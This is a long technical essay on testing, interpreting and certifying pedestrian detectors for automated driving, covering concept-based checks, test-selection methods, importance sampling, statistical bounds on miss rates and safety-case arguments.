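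1. Mark the concept in a set of images. They used COCO, in which people had already marked the joints of each person. Their program drew a line from hip to knee to ankle for "leg" and a filled circle for "eye", with a width of 5% of the person's height.
2. Run the images through the finished pedestrian detector and record the output of one layer. The weights of the pedestrian detector stay fixed.
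3. At each position, compute c = σ(w₁a₁ + … + w_m a_m + b). Here a₁ to a_m are the outputs of the m filters, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
4. Adjust only the weights w and the constant b until c is close to 1 on legs and close to 0 elsewhere.
5. Measure on new images how well the areas with a high c match the marked ones.

Suppose a layer has three filters, with outputs of 2, 0 and 1 at some position, and training has produced the weights 1.5, −1 and 0.5 and the constant −2. The sum is 3 + 0 + 0.5 − 2 = 1.5, so c is 0.82 and there is probably a leg. The weights define a direction in the space of filter outputs, and c rises as the outputs move in that direction. The concept detector has to be this simple because a large network could learn to recognise legs by itself, so we would learn little about the pedestrian detector from its success.

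Schwalbe and colleagues tested two detectors for five body-part concepts. With Mask R-CNN, the IoU between the predicted and marked areas was 0.42 for eyes, 0.26 for legs, 0.25 for arms, 0.13 for ankles and 0.12 for wrists. With the smaller EfficientDet D1, it ranged from 0.30 for eyes to 0.06 for ankles. These values are low, but the marked areas are only rough lines and circles, and the layer's grid is too coarse to match them closely.

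A concept detector can itself pick up accidental cues. If most of the legs in its training images stand on pavement, it may partly detect pavement. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) tested detectors of this general type for more than 50 concepts on seven types of network by varying the backgrounds. The detectors often captured the background, and some did worse on road scenes. According to the paper, a network's poor performance on animals in the road could therefore go unnoticed. Even low-effort ways of randomising the background made the detectors more robust.

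### Checking that a leg belongs to a person

Once a tester has detectors for body parts, they can check the pedestrian detector against common sense. If the activity in a layer indicates a head or a leg at some place, the detector should report a person there. Schwalbe and colleagues turn this rule into a calculation for every pixel. The value for "person" is the confidence of the box that covers the pixel, or zero if there is no box. To combine several body parts and check the rule, they use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. With only two parts, one of their versions works out as

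body part = leg + ankle − leg × ankle

alarm = body part × (1 − person)

| Case | Leg | Ankle | Body part | Person | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian found | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Pedestrian missed, legs visible in the layer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| Pedestrian missed, nothing visible in the layer | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |

The check needs no labels for the images it examines. It can also find pedestrians for whom the detector output no box, which uncertainty scores computed from boxes can't do. But as the last row shows, it can't find pedestrians who aren't represented in the chosen layer.

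A tester can turn violations into test cases by running a large set of unlabelled images through the detector, ranking them by their alarms, and looking for patterns among the worst ones. Schwalbe and colleagues did this by hand and found that Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small when an obstacle or the person's own posture split the body into separate visible parts. It also seemed to confuse people with animals and puppets. EfficientDet D1 missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. The tester can then collect or generate images that fit each pattern, such as people behind lamp posts or wearing scarves, and measure the miss rate on them.

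How much this ranking helps depends on how many images the tester can look at. Schwalbe and colleagues counted an image as faulty if the detector had missed at least half the pixels in some window about the size of a head. With the alarm threshold set high, the check on EfficientDet D1 found a tenth of the faulty images, and at least 95% of its alarms were correct. With the threshold set low, it found 98% of them, and at least 60% of its alarms were correct. However, other scores in the paper imply that nearly 60% of the images were faulty, so flagging every image would have been almost as accurate as using the low threshold. The high threshold is more useful. In a set of 1,000 images with 580 faulty ones, it would flag about 61 images, of which 58 would be faulty, while 61 random images would include about 35 faulty ones.

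The check worked less well on Mask R-CNN, the better detector. A randomly chosen faulty image had a stronger alarm than a randomly chosen sound one about 63% of the time for Mask R-CNN and 70% for EfficientDet D1, compared with 50% for guessing. Mask R-CNN also broke the rule less often, so such scores might be useful for comparing detectors, but two detectors are too few to establish this.

Testers can also reverse the rule and require every detected person to have a body part, which helps find false alarms. With either rule, a violation may come from an error in the concept detector or from a bad rule. Schwalbe and colleagues warn that assumptions about anatomy can lead to unfair safety guarantees. For example, a rule that every person has two legs would flag correct detections of amputees as possible errors.

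Besides rules, Schwalbe's doctoral thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), uses concept detectors to check whether similar concepts have similar directions in a layer, and whether the network's internal representation stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as a person's body size. Schwalbe also trains a simpler model, whose logic a person can read, to imitate the network's decisions using only the concept detectors' outputs.

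### Concepts the model represents but does not use

A concept detector may find "leg" in a layer even though the rest of the network ignores it, because only some of the layer's information about the image affects the final boxes. Showing that the network represents heads and legs therefore does not show that it uses them to find pedestrians.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to simple concept detectors in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. They note that an established method, TCAV, can measure whether a network uses a concept, such as legs. TCAV calculates how the output would change if a layer's activity moved slightly in the concept's direction. If the confidence for "person" would rise on 95 of 100 images of pedestrians, the pedestrian detector probably uses legs. If it would rise on about half of the images and fall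 on the rest, the concept has no consistent effect.

The objection is weaker against the logical check, which only requires the layer to contain the information. A violation shows a case where the layer contained evidence of a leg but the network did not turn it into a detection.

A harder problem is that testers find only the concepts they look for. Someone who trains detectors for heads, arms and legs will not learn that the network relies on zebra crossings. Dreyer and colleagues' SemanticLens method therefore starts from the network's neurons.

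1. For each neuron, collect the images that activate it most strongly, and crop them to the part that matters. About 30 are enough.
2. Convert the crops into embeddings with a model such as CLIP, and average them. The neuron is now a point in CLIP's shared space of images and text.
3. Write down concepts that the network should use for a class and concepts that it should not, and give each neuron the closest label.
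4. Calculate how much each neuron contributes to the network's decisions, using an extension of LRP.
5. Inspect by hand the important neurons that match no label.

Dreyer and colleagues applied this to ResNet50v2, a classifier of everyday photographs. For the class "ox", the important neurons included some for horns and short fur, but also for carts, palm trees and Indian people, since many of the training photographs show farmers at work. Some of these cues were found only in step 5, because no one had put them on the list. The network did not rely entirely on valid concepts for any of 26 other classes. For example, it used snow to recognise shovels and children to recognise screwdrivers.

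They then tested how much the cues for "ox" matter by generating images that contain the cues but no ox. When the images contained a single cue, the classifier scored real ox photographs higher than the generated images in more than 98% of comparisons. With all three cues, this fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the classifier's five most likely answers for over half of the generated images. The cues clearly influence the classifier, but each has little effect alone. Counting suspicious neurons can therefore make a weakness look more serious than it is, so the audit also needs to test how strongly the cues affect the classifier's output.

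SemanticLens reduces the dependence on the inspector's imagination without removing it. Its examples come from existing images, so if these show no electric scooters, the inspector won't see how a neuron responds to one. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things and get no clear label, which was common in VGG-16, an older network. The labels also depend on the accuracy of the model that supplies them, and CLIP was often wrong when it labelled pedestrians in railway images as young. Dreyer and colleagues worked with classifiers, and it would be harder to tell which part of the image a neuron is responding to in a street scene with many objects.

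Another approach is to build the concepts into the detector from the start. Feifel (2025), in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, changes both the network and the loss so that training makes the network's activity similar for the same body part and different for different parts. When the detector reports a person, a tester can see which body parts it found by comparing the activity with a stored vector for each part. Feifel trained the detector on labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones, and reports that it adapted well to real streets. The design does not guarantee that the vector for "leg" matches only legs, so a tester should still check it against table legs, posts and bare tree trunks.

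### Explanations in certification

Certification bodies have to decide whether to accept such inspections as evidence. For *Erklärbare Künstliche Intelligenz*, a German white paper on explainable AI, Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues interviewed 15 experts from industry, testing and certification bodies, and applied research. The experts saw high potential in explanations for finding errors and biases, checking whether a model is plausible during development, and understanding the data, but little potential for making reliable statements about a system's safety. They considered a complete explanation of a whole model ideal for certification but unrealistic.

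Some experts expected explanations to have little influence on certification because they are neither robust nor complete enough. Others argued that explanations are valuable if human examiners interpret them, because they help find errors early, which is the main purpose of safety work. For future testing, most of the experts named other methods, such as formal proofs of particular properties and better estimates of a model's uncertainty. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are. The views are consistent with experiments, though, in which inspection has uncovered real cues but has never shown that a model has none.

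Several of the experts raised the problem that different methods explain the same decision differently. The white paper illustrates this with a photograph of a butterfly and six heatmaps, some of which highlight different areas. A developer could therefore try several methods and submit the heatmap that looks most reassuring.

Certifiers usually check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets a standard and assume that the evidence is correct. But a manufacturer can unknowingly submit an incorrect explanation as evidence. According to Fresz and colleagues, manufacturers can hardly guarantee at present that an explanation is correct, so certifiers may have to examine how it was produced, which requires considerable expertise. Developers can make this easier by submitting the follow-up experiment along with the heatmap. An assessor who doubts the heatmap can still paint over the zebra crossings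 in a few hundred images and count how many pedestrians the detector misses.

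## Whether tests chosen to find failures can show how often they occur

An assessor who paints over zebra crossings and counts the missed pedestrians learns whether the detector relies on the stripes. But this count can't show how many pedestrians the detector will miss in a year of ordinary driving, because crossings on ordinary streets still have their stripes.

People looking for failures want difficult images, since each miss may lead them to a fault that developers can repair. However, the share of misses among those images is not a miss rate for the road. People who estimate risk want images drawn at random from the conditions in which the car will drive, so that the share of misses in the test matches the share on the road, but such a sample contains few failures to learn from. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, trace both aims to conventional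 software testing, where engineers call the first debug testing and the second operational testing.

### Fifteen selection methods compared

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* compares how well 15 methods of choosing test inputs work for finding errors, estimating accuracy on the whole pool, and retraining. The researchers used 13 networks that read handwritten digits, steer a car, classify film reviews or recognise malicious Android apps. They tested these in 30 settings, some with corrupted, adversarial or otherwise shifted inputs, and labelled 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs each time. Five of the methods don't work for steering, which leaves 1,640 combinations of method, setting and number of labelled inputs.

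In the first setting, a small network reads digits with 94.86% accuracy. DeepGini picks images for which the network's output probabilities are close together. Over the four budgets, which averaged 125 images, it found an average of 68.75 errors, compared with 6.75 for random choice. The network therefore misread more than half of DeepGini's images, although it misreads only about one in 20 of all images. A tester who used the network's accuracy on DeepGini's images to estimate its overall accuracy would be off by 51.94 percentage points, compared with 0.75 for random images.

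The other settings show the same pattern. Some of the averages below are calculated from the results for individual settings.

| Method | Errors found, classifiers | Accuracy estimate off by | Errors found, steering | Accuracy estimate off by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 15.6 | 2.0 points | 38.3 | 1.6 points |
| DeepGini | 59.1 | 35.9 points | – | – |
| Distance-based surprise (DSA) | 105.1 | 73.1 points | – | – |
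| Neuron coverage | 8.6 | 13.8 points | 66.1 | 20.0 points |

DSA, which picks inputs far from the training data, did best at finding errors and worst at estimating accuracy. One film-review network got wrong an average of 123 of the 125 inputs DSA picked. This success is surprising because Weiss and Tonella had found DSA slightly worse than the simple uncertainty scores on clean digits. The result needs to be replicated before testers rely on it.

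Neuron coverage found fewer errors than random choice on classifiers, in line with most earlier evidence, but it was in the best group in six of eight steering settings. Steering has no natural cutoff between right and wrong, so the researchers averaged the error count over 11 thresholds from 0 to 25 degrees. Neuron coverage may do better on steering because sharp turns both activate more neurons and are harder to steer, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

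None of the 13 networks is an object detector, and the budgets were small, although one extra experiment with up to 1,000 film reviews gave similar results. The exact figures therefore may not apply to pedestrian detection, but the direction of the effect should, because any method that succeeds in finding errors produces a test set that overrepresents them.

Random choice also looks better in the table than it would in a safety case. The third digit network gets 1.32% of images wrong, and the estimate from random images was off by 1.28 percentage points on average. That is small compared with the network's accuracy, but almost as large as its error rate.

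### Weighting the results

All these accuracy figures come from the chosen inputs without correction. A tester who knows how the test set differs from operating conditions can correct for the difference and better estimate accuracy in use.

Suppose that partly hidden pedestrians at dusk are 2% of the pedestrians a car meets. A tester draws 500 of them at random, and another 500 from everyone else. The detector misses 100 of the first group (20%) and five of the second (1%). The raw miss rate is 105/1,000, or 10.5%. Weighting each group by its share of operation gives

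miss rate = 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.38%

The raw rate was more than seven times too high.

The weighted estimate has a standard error, or typical distance from the truth, of about 0.44 percentage points. Most of this comes from the second group, where the estimate rests on five misses. A simple random sample of 1,000 pedestrians would have a standard error of 0.37 points, but it would include only about 20 who were partly hidden at dusk, too few to distinguish a miss rate of 20% from one of 10%. The best split for estimating the overall rate would be about 76 pedestrians from this slice and 924 from the rest, with a standard error of 0.33 points. Some oversampling of the slice therefore improves the estimates of both its miss rate and the overall rate. Moving more of the 1,000 tests to the slice beyond that point would improve the estimate for the slice but worsen the overall one.

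Weighting only works if the tester draws images at random within each group. If they had picked the 500 darkest images by hand, the 20% would apply only to those images. Wiesbrock, who reweights existing test results in a similar way, warns that this changes their statistical significance, so the tester has to recalculate it. If a common condition has only a few test images, those images can receive much of the total weight.

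The operating shares may also be uncertain. If the tester knows only that the slice makes up between 1% and 5% of pedestrians, the estimate ranges from 1.19% to 1.95%, before accounting for sampling error. The tester can narrow this range by recording the light and occlusion for a random sample of pedestrians, without drawing exact boxes around them.

Each group's share of the inputs can also change. If the slice grows to 10% in winter, the miss rate rises to 2.9% even though the detector hasn't changed. A tester who kept separate results for each group can recalculate the rate without new labels. Guerriero and colleagues warn that even a representative sample will overestimate accuracy if conditions later drift towards inputs that cause errors. Reweighting can't help with something new, such as the first electric scooters, because there are no results to weight.

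### Choosing images with known probabilities

The same correction works for individual images. In the earlier pool of 10,000 images, the detector is uncertain about 1,000 and gets 350 of those wrong, and is confident about 9,000 and gets 90 of those wrong. If a tester labels 500 images drawn at random from each group, each image in the uncertain group has a 1 in 2 chance of being labeled, and each image in the confident group has a 1 in 18 chance.

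The tester will find about 180 errors, 175 among the uncertain images and five among the confident ones, compared with about 44 in a random sample of the same size. To estimate the error rate, the tester divides each error by its image's chance of selection, so an error on an uncertain image counts as two and an error on a confident image counts as 18. This method, called importance sampling, gives 175 × 2 + 5 × 18 = 440 errors in 10,000 images, or 4.4%, which matches the true rate.

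A tester who labels only the 1,000 most uncertain images cannot make this correction, because the confident images had no chance of being selected. DeepGini's test sets in the comparison of 15 methods have this problem. Very small selection chances also make the estimate unstable, because each error found among those images gets a large weight. If the tester happened to find two confident errors instead of five, the estimate would be 3.9%, and with nine it would be 5.1%.

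Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, adjust the chances while the labelling goes on.

1. Train a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the correct answers.
2. Give each unlabelled image a chance of selection proportional to the loss that the surrogate predicts for the model under test, with a minimum chance for every image.
3. Draw an image, label it, and record the loss.
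4. Retrain the surrogate with the new label if there is time, and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.
5. Compute the weighted average of the recorded losses.

With N for the number of images in the pool, M for the number of labels, and q_m for the chance with which the tester drew the m-th image from those remaining,

estimate = (1/M) × Σ v_m × loss_m

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1)

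When the tester labels 1,000 images from a pool of 10,000, the first image picked has a weight of 1 if its chance of being picked was average. The weight is 0.28 if that chance was five times the average, and 4.6 if it was a fifth of the average. When the tester labels the whole pool, every weight is 1 and the result is the ordinary average.

On two sets of small images with ten classes each, this method needed about a quarter as many labels as random choice for the same precision. On a set with 100 classes, it needed about half as many. The choice of surrogate matters a great deal. For a network trained on only 250 images, using the network's own uncertainty as the guide gave worse estimates than random choice. When a network is overconfident, its worst errors have very little chance of being selected. A random forest, a much simpler model, worked best in that experiment, apparently because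 its mistakes differed from the network's. Kossen and colleagues therefore advise against relying on the tested model alone.

Guerriero and colleagues designed DeepEST to find many errors and estimate accuracy from the same labelled images. The program usually picks images that show signs of error, such as low confidence, but picks one in five at random. It then corrects the accuracy estimate for the images' unequal chances of being picked. They tested it on five image classifiers with 200 labels each. The version guided by confidence found between 2.3 and 23.5 times as many errors as random sampling, but its accuracy estimates were less precise for all five. Another version combined confidence with DSA and found 1.9 to 8.7 times as many errors. Its estimates were more precise than those from random sampling for three classifiers and less precise for two. The same tests can therefore find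 many errors and estimate accuracy, but choosing them to find the most errors can make the estimate less precise.

*Empirical Insights* seems to contradict this, reporting that DeepEST's accuracy estimates were off by 22.68 points on classifiers. This is probably because the researchers used DeepEST to choose the inputs but left out its correction. In the first digit setting, DeepEST found 38 errors in an average of 125 images, or 30.4%. The true error rate is 5.14%, so the raw figure is about 25 points too high, which is close to the reported discrepancy of 25.57 points.

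Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, also found that, with statistical sampling methods, finding failures did not systematically conflict with estimating how often they occur. They compared 13 selection strategies on 17 models that classify program code, and the results varied considerably between tasks and models.

More recent work has extended active testing in ways that may matter for safety. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to much larger models. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) adds easily obtained predictions from another model and derives confidence intervals, which are more important in a safety case than a single best estimate. These intervals are valid asymptotically, meaning that the stated confidence holds only as the number of labels becomes large, and that number could be very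 large for a detector that rarely misses anyone.

### When the test finds no failures

When Guerriero and colleagues tested one digit classifier with a small budget, 18 of their 30 random samples contained no errors. Each of those 18 gives an estimated accuracy of 100%, but the true accuracy was 99.05%. With 50 images, the smallest budget they tried, about this many error-free samples would be expected, because the chance that a sample contains no errors is 0.9905⁵⁰, or 0.62.

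A test without failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If a detector misses a share p of pedestrians, the chance that it finds all n in a random sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

If a detector misses none of n pedestrians, the tester can state with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 3/n, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. For 3,000 pedestrians the limit is 0.1%, because a detector with a higher miss rate would find all of them less than one time in 20. For 50 images the limit is 6%, and reporting that is much more honest than reporting "100% accurate". With one miss the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with two misses to about 6.3/n.

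A developer should plan for more than 3/p images, because even a good detector will probably miss someone. If the true miss rate is 0.05%, half the target, the detector has only a 22% chance of finding all 3,000 pedestrians. Wiesbrock gives a formula for the sample size needed to tell the two rates apart. A test with a 5% chance of rejecting a detector at 0.05% and a 5% chance of accepting one at 0.1% needs about 31,500 pedestrians.

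Testing on randomly chosen cases cannot practically show that a failure rate is very low. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, an automatic train may miss at most one in 100 million people on the track. Showing this would take 300 million randomly chosen cases without a miss. He adds that the requirement has to hold for each group, because the system could meet it on average while missing people with dark skin twice as often as allowed. Testing would therefore take 300 million cases per group.

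Driving has the same limitation. To show that a car has fewer than one fatal failure in 100 million kilometres, a developer needs 300 million kilometres without one. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 50 km/h day and night would take nearly seven years to drive that far. By then the developer would have replaced the detector several times and would need new evidence for each version. The cars would also have no pedestrian nearby for most of that distance. Driving is more useful for measuring how often conditions occur and for discovering conditions that nobody listed.

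### Video frames are not independent

The 3/n limit assumes that the outcomes for different images are independent. Suppose a camera films 100 different pedestrians for three seconds each at 30 frames per second, and the detector finds them in all 9,000 frames. Treating the frames as independent gives an upper limit of 0.033% on the miss rate. But if the detector either finds a person in every frame or misses them in every frame, the test has only 100 independent outcomes and the limit is 3%, which is 90 times as high.

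Real detectors are somewhere in between. With m frames per person and a correlation r between the outcomes of any two frames of the same person, the effective sample size is approximately

n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 90 frames per person and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the 9,000 frames give about as much information as 198 independent ones, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 1.5%. The correlation is hard to measure when there are hardly any misses, so counting each person once is simpler and safer.

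Even results for different people may not be independent. If all 100 crossed the same sunny square on the same afternoon, their miss rate is weak evidence about other streets or about rain. The tester can check for this by computing the miss rate separately for each drive. If it varies much more between drives than chance would explain, the precision of the overall estimate depends more on the number of drives than on the number of pedestrians.

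### From a collision target to a miss rate

Whether a miss rate is low enough depends on how many people the car would hit as a result. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) therefore derives the requirements for pedestrian detection from crash risk. For each scenario, these requirements specify a detection range and limits on uncertainty and timing. *The missing link* (2021) uses measures that count only hazardous errors, such as pedestrians missed within 20 metres. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) counts an object as relevant only if the car has to respond to it.

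An example with invented numbers shows how to get from the vehicle to the detector.

1. The car may hit at most one pedestrian in 10 million hours because it detected them too late.
2. It meets a pedestrian for whom it has to brake once every ten hours, so 10 million hours contain one million such encounters.
3. One late detection in 100 ends in a collision. In the other 99 cases the radar notices the pedestrian, or the pedestrian steps back. The detector may therefore be late 100 times.
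4. The target for the detector is 100 late detections in a million encounters, or one in 10,000.

A developer can test this target with 30,000 randomly chosen encounters if none of the detections is late. Testing the original target by driving would take 30 million hours without a collision. The test is shorter because of the numbers assumed in steps 2 and 3, so the developer needs separate evidence for them. If the radar tends to overlook the same small children as the camera, perhaps one late detection in ten ends in a collision. The target then becomes one late detection in 100,000 encounters, and the test needs 300,000 encounters.

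The target of at most one missed pedestrian in 10,000 should apply to whole encounters rather than single images. Suppose the detector has ten images to find a pedestrian in time. If misses are independent, it can miss 40% of pedestrians in each image and still meet the target, because 0.4¹⁰ is about one in 10,000. If a detector that misses someone once misses them in all ten images, it can miss only 0.01% of pedestrians in each image. The assumption about independence therefore changes the permitted miss rate per image by a factor of 4,000. The very low crash probability that Innes and Ramamoorthy calculated with a perception error model rests on the same kind of assumption.

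Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, give an example of automated braking in which separate statistics on perception and on operating conditions can prove or disprove the vehicle's safety. They distinguish necessary conditions for safety from sufficient ones. If a detector fails a necessary condition, the developer can rule out the vehicle without further driving. If it fails only a sufficient condition, the vehicle may still be safe, but the developer needs another argument to show that.

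The developer can also set targets for smaller parts of the operating conditions. *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception* (2022) proposes this and distributes the testing effort according to the risk in each part. People looking for failures would run most of their tests in much the same parts, so here the two sides want similar data.

### Testing again after a repair

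Once developers have retrained a detector on images of pedestrians it missed, they can no longer use those images to measure its miss rate, because the detector may have learned those particular images or, at best, that kind of image. *Empirical Insights* grouped similar errors together, retrained networks on 85% of one group, and tested them on the remaining 15%. For handwritten digits, accuracy rose by an average of 67 percentage points on the remaining images, but by only 21 on other groups of errors.

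Test images lose some of their value when they are used to choose between versions of a detector, even if nobody trains on them. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on the same 1,000 pedestrians and keeps the best one. If all 20 have a true miss rate of 2% and their errors are unrelated, the best will typically miss about 1.2% by luck. Versions of the same detector share many errors, so the real effect is smaller, but it always favours the developer.

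Removing the difficult images from the pool also makes the measured error rate too low. The detector gets 4.4% of the 10,000 images in the pool wrong. If the developer takes out the 1,000 uncertain images for retraining and tests on the other 9,000, the error rate is 1%, even if the retraining changed nothing. The researchers avoided mistaking this drop for an improvement by testing the old and new networks on the same remaining inputs. This comparison measures the improvement fairly, but it does not give the error rate in operation.

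Repairing a model's known failures can also make it less accurate on other inputs. In one malware setting, retraining a network only on the inputs that DSA had chosen lowered its accuracy by 27.9 points, even though DSA had been the best method for finding errors. A tester should keep the old failures to check that they do not return, and collect new examples of pedestrians from the weak slice, on different drives, to see whether the repair works for people the detector has never seen. Estimating the overall miss rate requires a new random sample.

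### A trial that both sides could accept

None of these experiments tested whether weighted results from targeted tests give a reliable miss rate for an object detector. To find out, researchers would need a large set of real pedestrian encounters, perhaps 200,000, from drives that the developers never used for training. They would label all of them once to learn the detector's true rate of late detections and the kinds of encounters it handles poorly.

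They could then draw 1,000 small test sets with equal labelling costs. Half the sets would be random and half would favour difficult encounters, with each encounter's chance of selection recorded. For every set, they would compute a 95% confidence interval for the rate of late detections and count the weak slices found. They should repeat this with drives from the following winter, using only the new operating shares and the old test results.

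People who estimate risk would have little reason to reject targeted tests if about 95% of the weighted intervals contained the true rate and were no wider than those from random samples. If only 80% contained it, perhaps because a few confident misses had very large weights, those who look for failures would have to use random samples to estimate the miss rate. A collection of this size could not settle the argument for extremely rare failures, since even 200,000 independent encounters without a late detection would only show that the rate is below 0.0015%.

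A developer can spend part of the labelling budget on random images and part on difficult ones, and save each image's probability of selection with its label. These probabilities take almost no effort to record at the time and usually cannot be reconstructed later.

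## What a safety assessor can conclude from the tests

After testing, the developer gives the assessor a claim about the detector, the test results, and a written argument that connects the results to the claim. The assessor has to decide whether the results support the claim, and whether anything the developer left out would change that decision.

### A claim about pedestrians at dusk

Safety engineers often draw this argument as a tree, using goal structuring notation (GSN). The claim is at the top, the reasoning that splits it into narrower claims is below it, and each branch ends in evidence. Boxes at the side record assumptions and context, so an assessor can dispute them one by one.

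The following fragment of a safety case uses invented numbers. The developer claims that, on lit city streets at dusk and at up to 50 km/h, version 4.2 of the detector is late for fewer than 1% of the pedestrians for whom the car has to brake. "Late" means that the detector first reports the person when the car can no longer stop. The developer submits five results:

- In 600 encounters drawn at random from 60 drives at dusk, the detector was late once.
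- The test set contains every possible pair of values of ten operating conditions.
- A slice search found that the detector does worst on partly hidden people in dark coats. In 50 new encounters with such people, drawn at random from other drives, it was late four times.
- In 200 simulated scenes of a child stepping out from behind a van, it was late 30 times.
- Painting over the zebra crossings in 300 images raised the number of missed pedestrians from six to seven.

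Only the random sample directly supports the 1% claim. It had one late detection in 600 encounters, which gives an upper limit of 0.79% on the rate of late detections, with 95% confidence. The claim therefore holds if the encounters are independent and represent driving at dusk.

The slice result is evidence against the detector, but it does not refute the claim about the average rate of late detections. The detector was late for 8% of partly hidden people in dark coats, and the true rate is probably between 2% and 19%. If these people make up 3% of pedestrians at dusk, they add about 0.24 percentage points to the overall rate. The random sample would then contain about 18 of them, with one or two late detections, which is consistent with the one late detection observed. The assessor can accept the claim about the average, but should ask for a second claim that sets a maximum rate for each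 known weak slice. To support the second claim, the developer might retrain the detector, make the car drive more slowly at dusk, or show that the radar detects these people.

The assessor can't estimate a failure rate from the 30 simulated failures, because the developer chose a difficult scene on purpose. The failures are a good reason to ask for a staged test with a child-sized dummy. The zebra crossings seem to matter little, but the detector may still rely on some other accidental cue.

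The claim also depends on the labels. The labellers worked from the same dark images as the detector. Suppose they overlooked five pedestrians, and the detector was late for three of them. The true result is then four late detections in 605 encounters, the upper limit rises to 1.5%, and the claim fails. A second team could check for this by relabelling some of the drives with the help of lidar.

The season and the state of the road also matter. If the developer recorded the drives in September, and partly hidden people in dark coats make up 15% of pedestrians in December, this slice alone adds 1.2 percentage points. The stopping distance at 50 km/h might grow from 12 metres on a dry road to 19 on a wet one, so a detection at 15 metres would be in time only on the dry road.

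Some doubt remains even if all these assumptions hold. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, there is a 55% chance that the 600 encounters include no wheelchair user. The assessor could therefore accept that version 4.2 is probably late for fewer than 1% of pedestrians on dry roads, in the cities and the season of the recorded drives. This is narrower than the original claim, and the developer can use the difference to decide which tests to run next.

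### What to ask for with each result

The five results support different conclusions, and the assessor needs different material to check each of them.

| Result | What it supports | What the assessor needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage figure | The tests included the listed conditions, or activated the counted parts of the network | The list, the rules that exclude combinations, the number of images per cell, a hand-checked sample of the metadata |
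| List of weak slices | The detector does worse on these groups | Every property searched, the minimum slice size, the correction for chance findings, results on separate drives |
| Generated failures | The detector can fail on scenes like these | The scene files or prompts, the number of scenes tried, results on real or staged versions |
| Concept check | The output depends on a certain cue, or hardly changes without it | The altered images, a control change of the same size, the layer and method used |
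| Failure rate | How often the detector fails in the conditions sampled | The sampling rule, each image's chance of selection, the definition of a failure, the labels |

For all five, the assessor should know where the data came from. The developer should list the date and place of every drive and say which drives supplied training images. The assessor can then search the test set for near-copies of the training images.

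Failed tests are the easiest results for a developer to leave out. Suppose a detector detects 2% of pedestrians too late. A random sample of 150 encounters has about a 5% chance of containing no late detections, in which case the developer could report an upper limit of 2% on the rate of late detections. If the developer draws five such samples and submits only the best, the chance that it contains no late detections rises to 22%. The assessor can prevent this by asking the developer to deposit the selection rule and the planned number of tests before anyone labels the images.

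The assessor also needs to know which model the developer tested. Retraining can change every weight in the network, so a result for version 4.1 is only indirect evidence about version 4.2. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short number computed from the file of weights, changes if even one weight changes. The assessor can compare the fingerprint of the tested model with that of the model in the car. The fingerprint should also cover the confidence threshold and other processing steps, since these affect the miss rate.

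If the developer lets the assessor run the model, the assessor can rerun part of the evaluation with the code and a few hundred images. This doesn't require access to the training data or the network's design.

### KI Absicherung

The German project KI Absicherung, which ran from July 2019 to June 2022, tried to give such arguments a common structure. In *Schlussbericht KI-Absicherung*, the final report of the supplier Valeo, Nagel (2022) describes the aim as turning the "black box" of a neural network into an ever lighter "grey box" that engineers can observe, assess and influence. The project sorted its methods into those that change the model, look inside it, examine it from outside, or combine these approaches. Nagel compares them to medical methods, ranging from watching for symptoms to taking a temperature, injecting a contrast agent and operating.

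The project then connected the methods to safety arguments through evidence workstreams, groups that brought together the people who develop a method, prepare the data, design the tests and write the safety case. Each group had to show that a measure reduced a particular weakness before the safety engineer could use it as evidence. Nagel lists GSN trees for a network's robustness to different disturbances and for the brittleness workstream, and a reusable pattern for arguing that a dataset is representative.

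The partners also tried to calculate how strongly several pieces of evidence together support a claim. As an example, they applied Dempster-Shafer theory to a simplified argument about robustness. In this theory, an expert divides a total of 1 among "the claim is true", "the claim is false" and "don't know". An expert might assign 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 after a test with simulated rain, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 after a test with camera noise. The calculation multiplies the values for each pair of verdicts, one from each test, drops the 0.17 that falls on contradictory pairs, and rescales the rest to total 1. The combined values are 0.76 for true, 0.13 for false and 0.11 for don't know.

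The two tests together seem to support the claim more strongly than either does alone, but the rule for combining them assumes that they are independent. If both used the same 500 sunny street scenes, both miss the same conditions, and the calculation counts much of the support twice. The starting values are also expert judgements, so two assessors may choose different values and reach different totals.

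Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* describes the project's core result as an industry consensus on how to build an evidence-based safety argument, and says the results would go to the committee working on the standard ISO/PAS 8800. An assessor can spot a missing part more easily when every safety case has the same structure. However, manufacturers, suppliers and researchers agreeing on a method doesn't establish that any particular detector is safe, and Nagel still called the assurance of AI functions one of the greatest unsolved challenges in the field.

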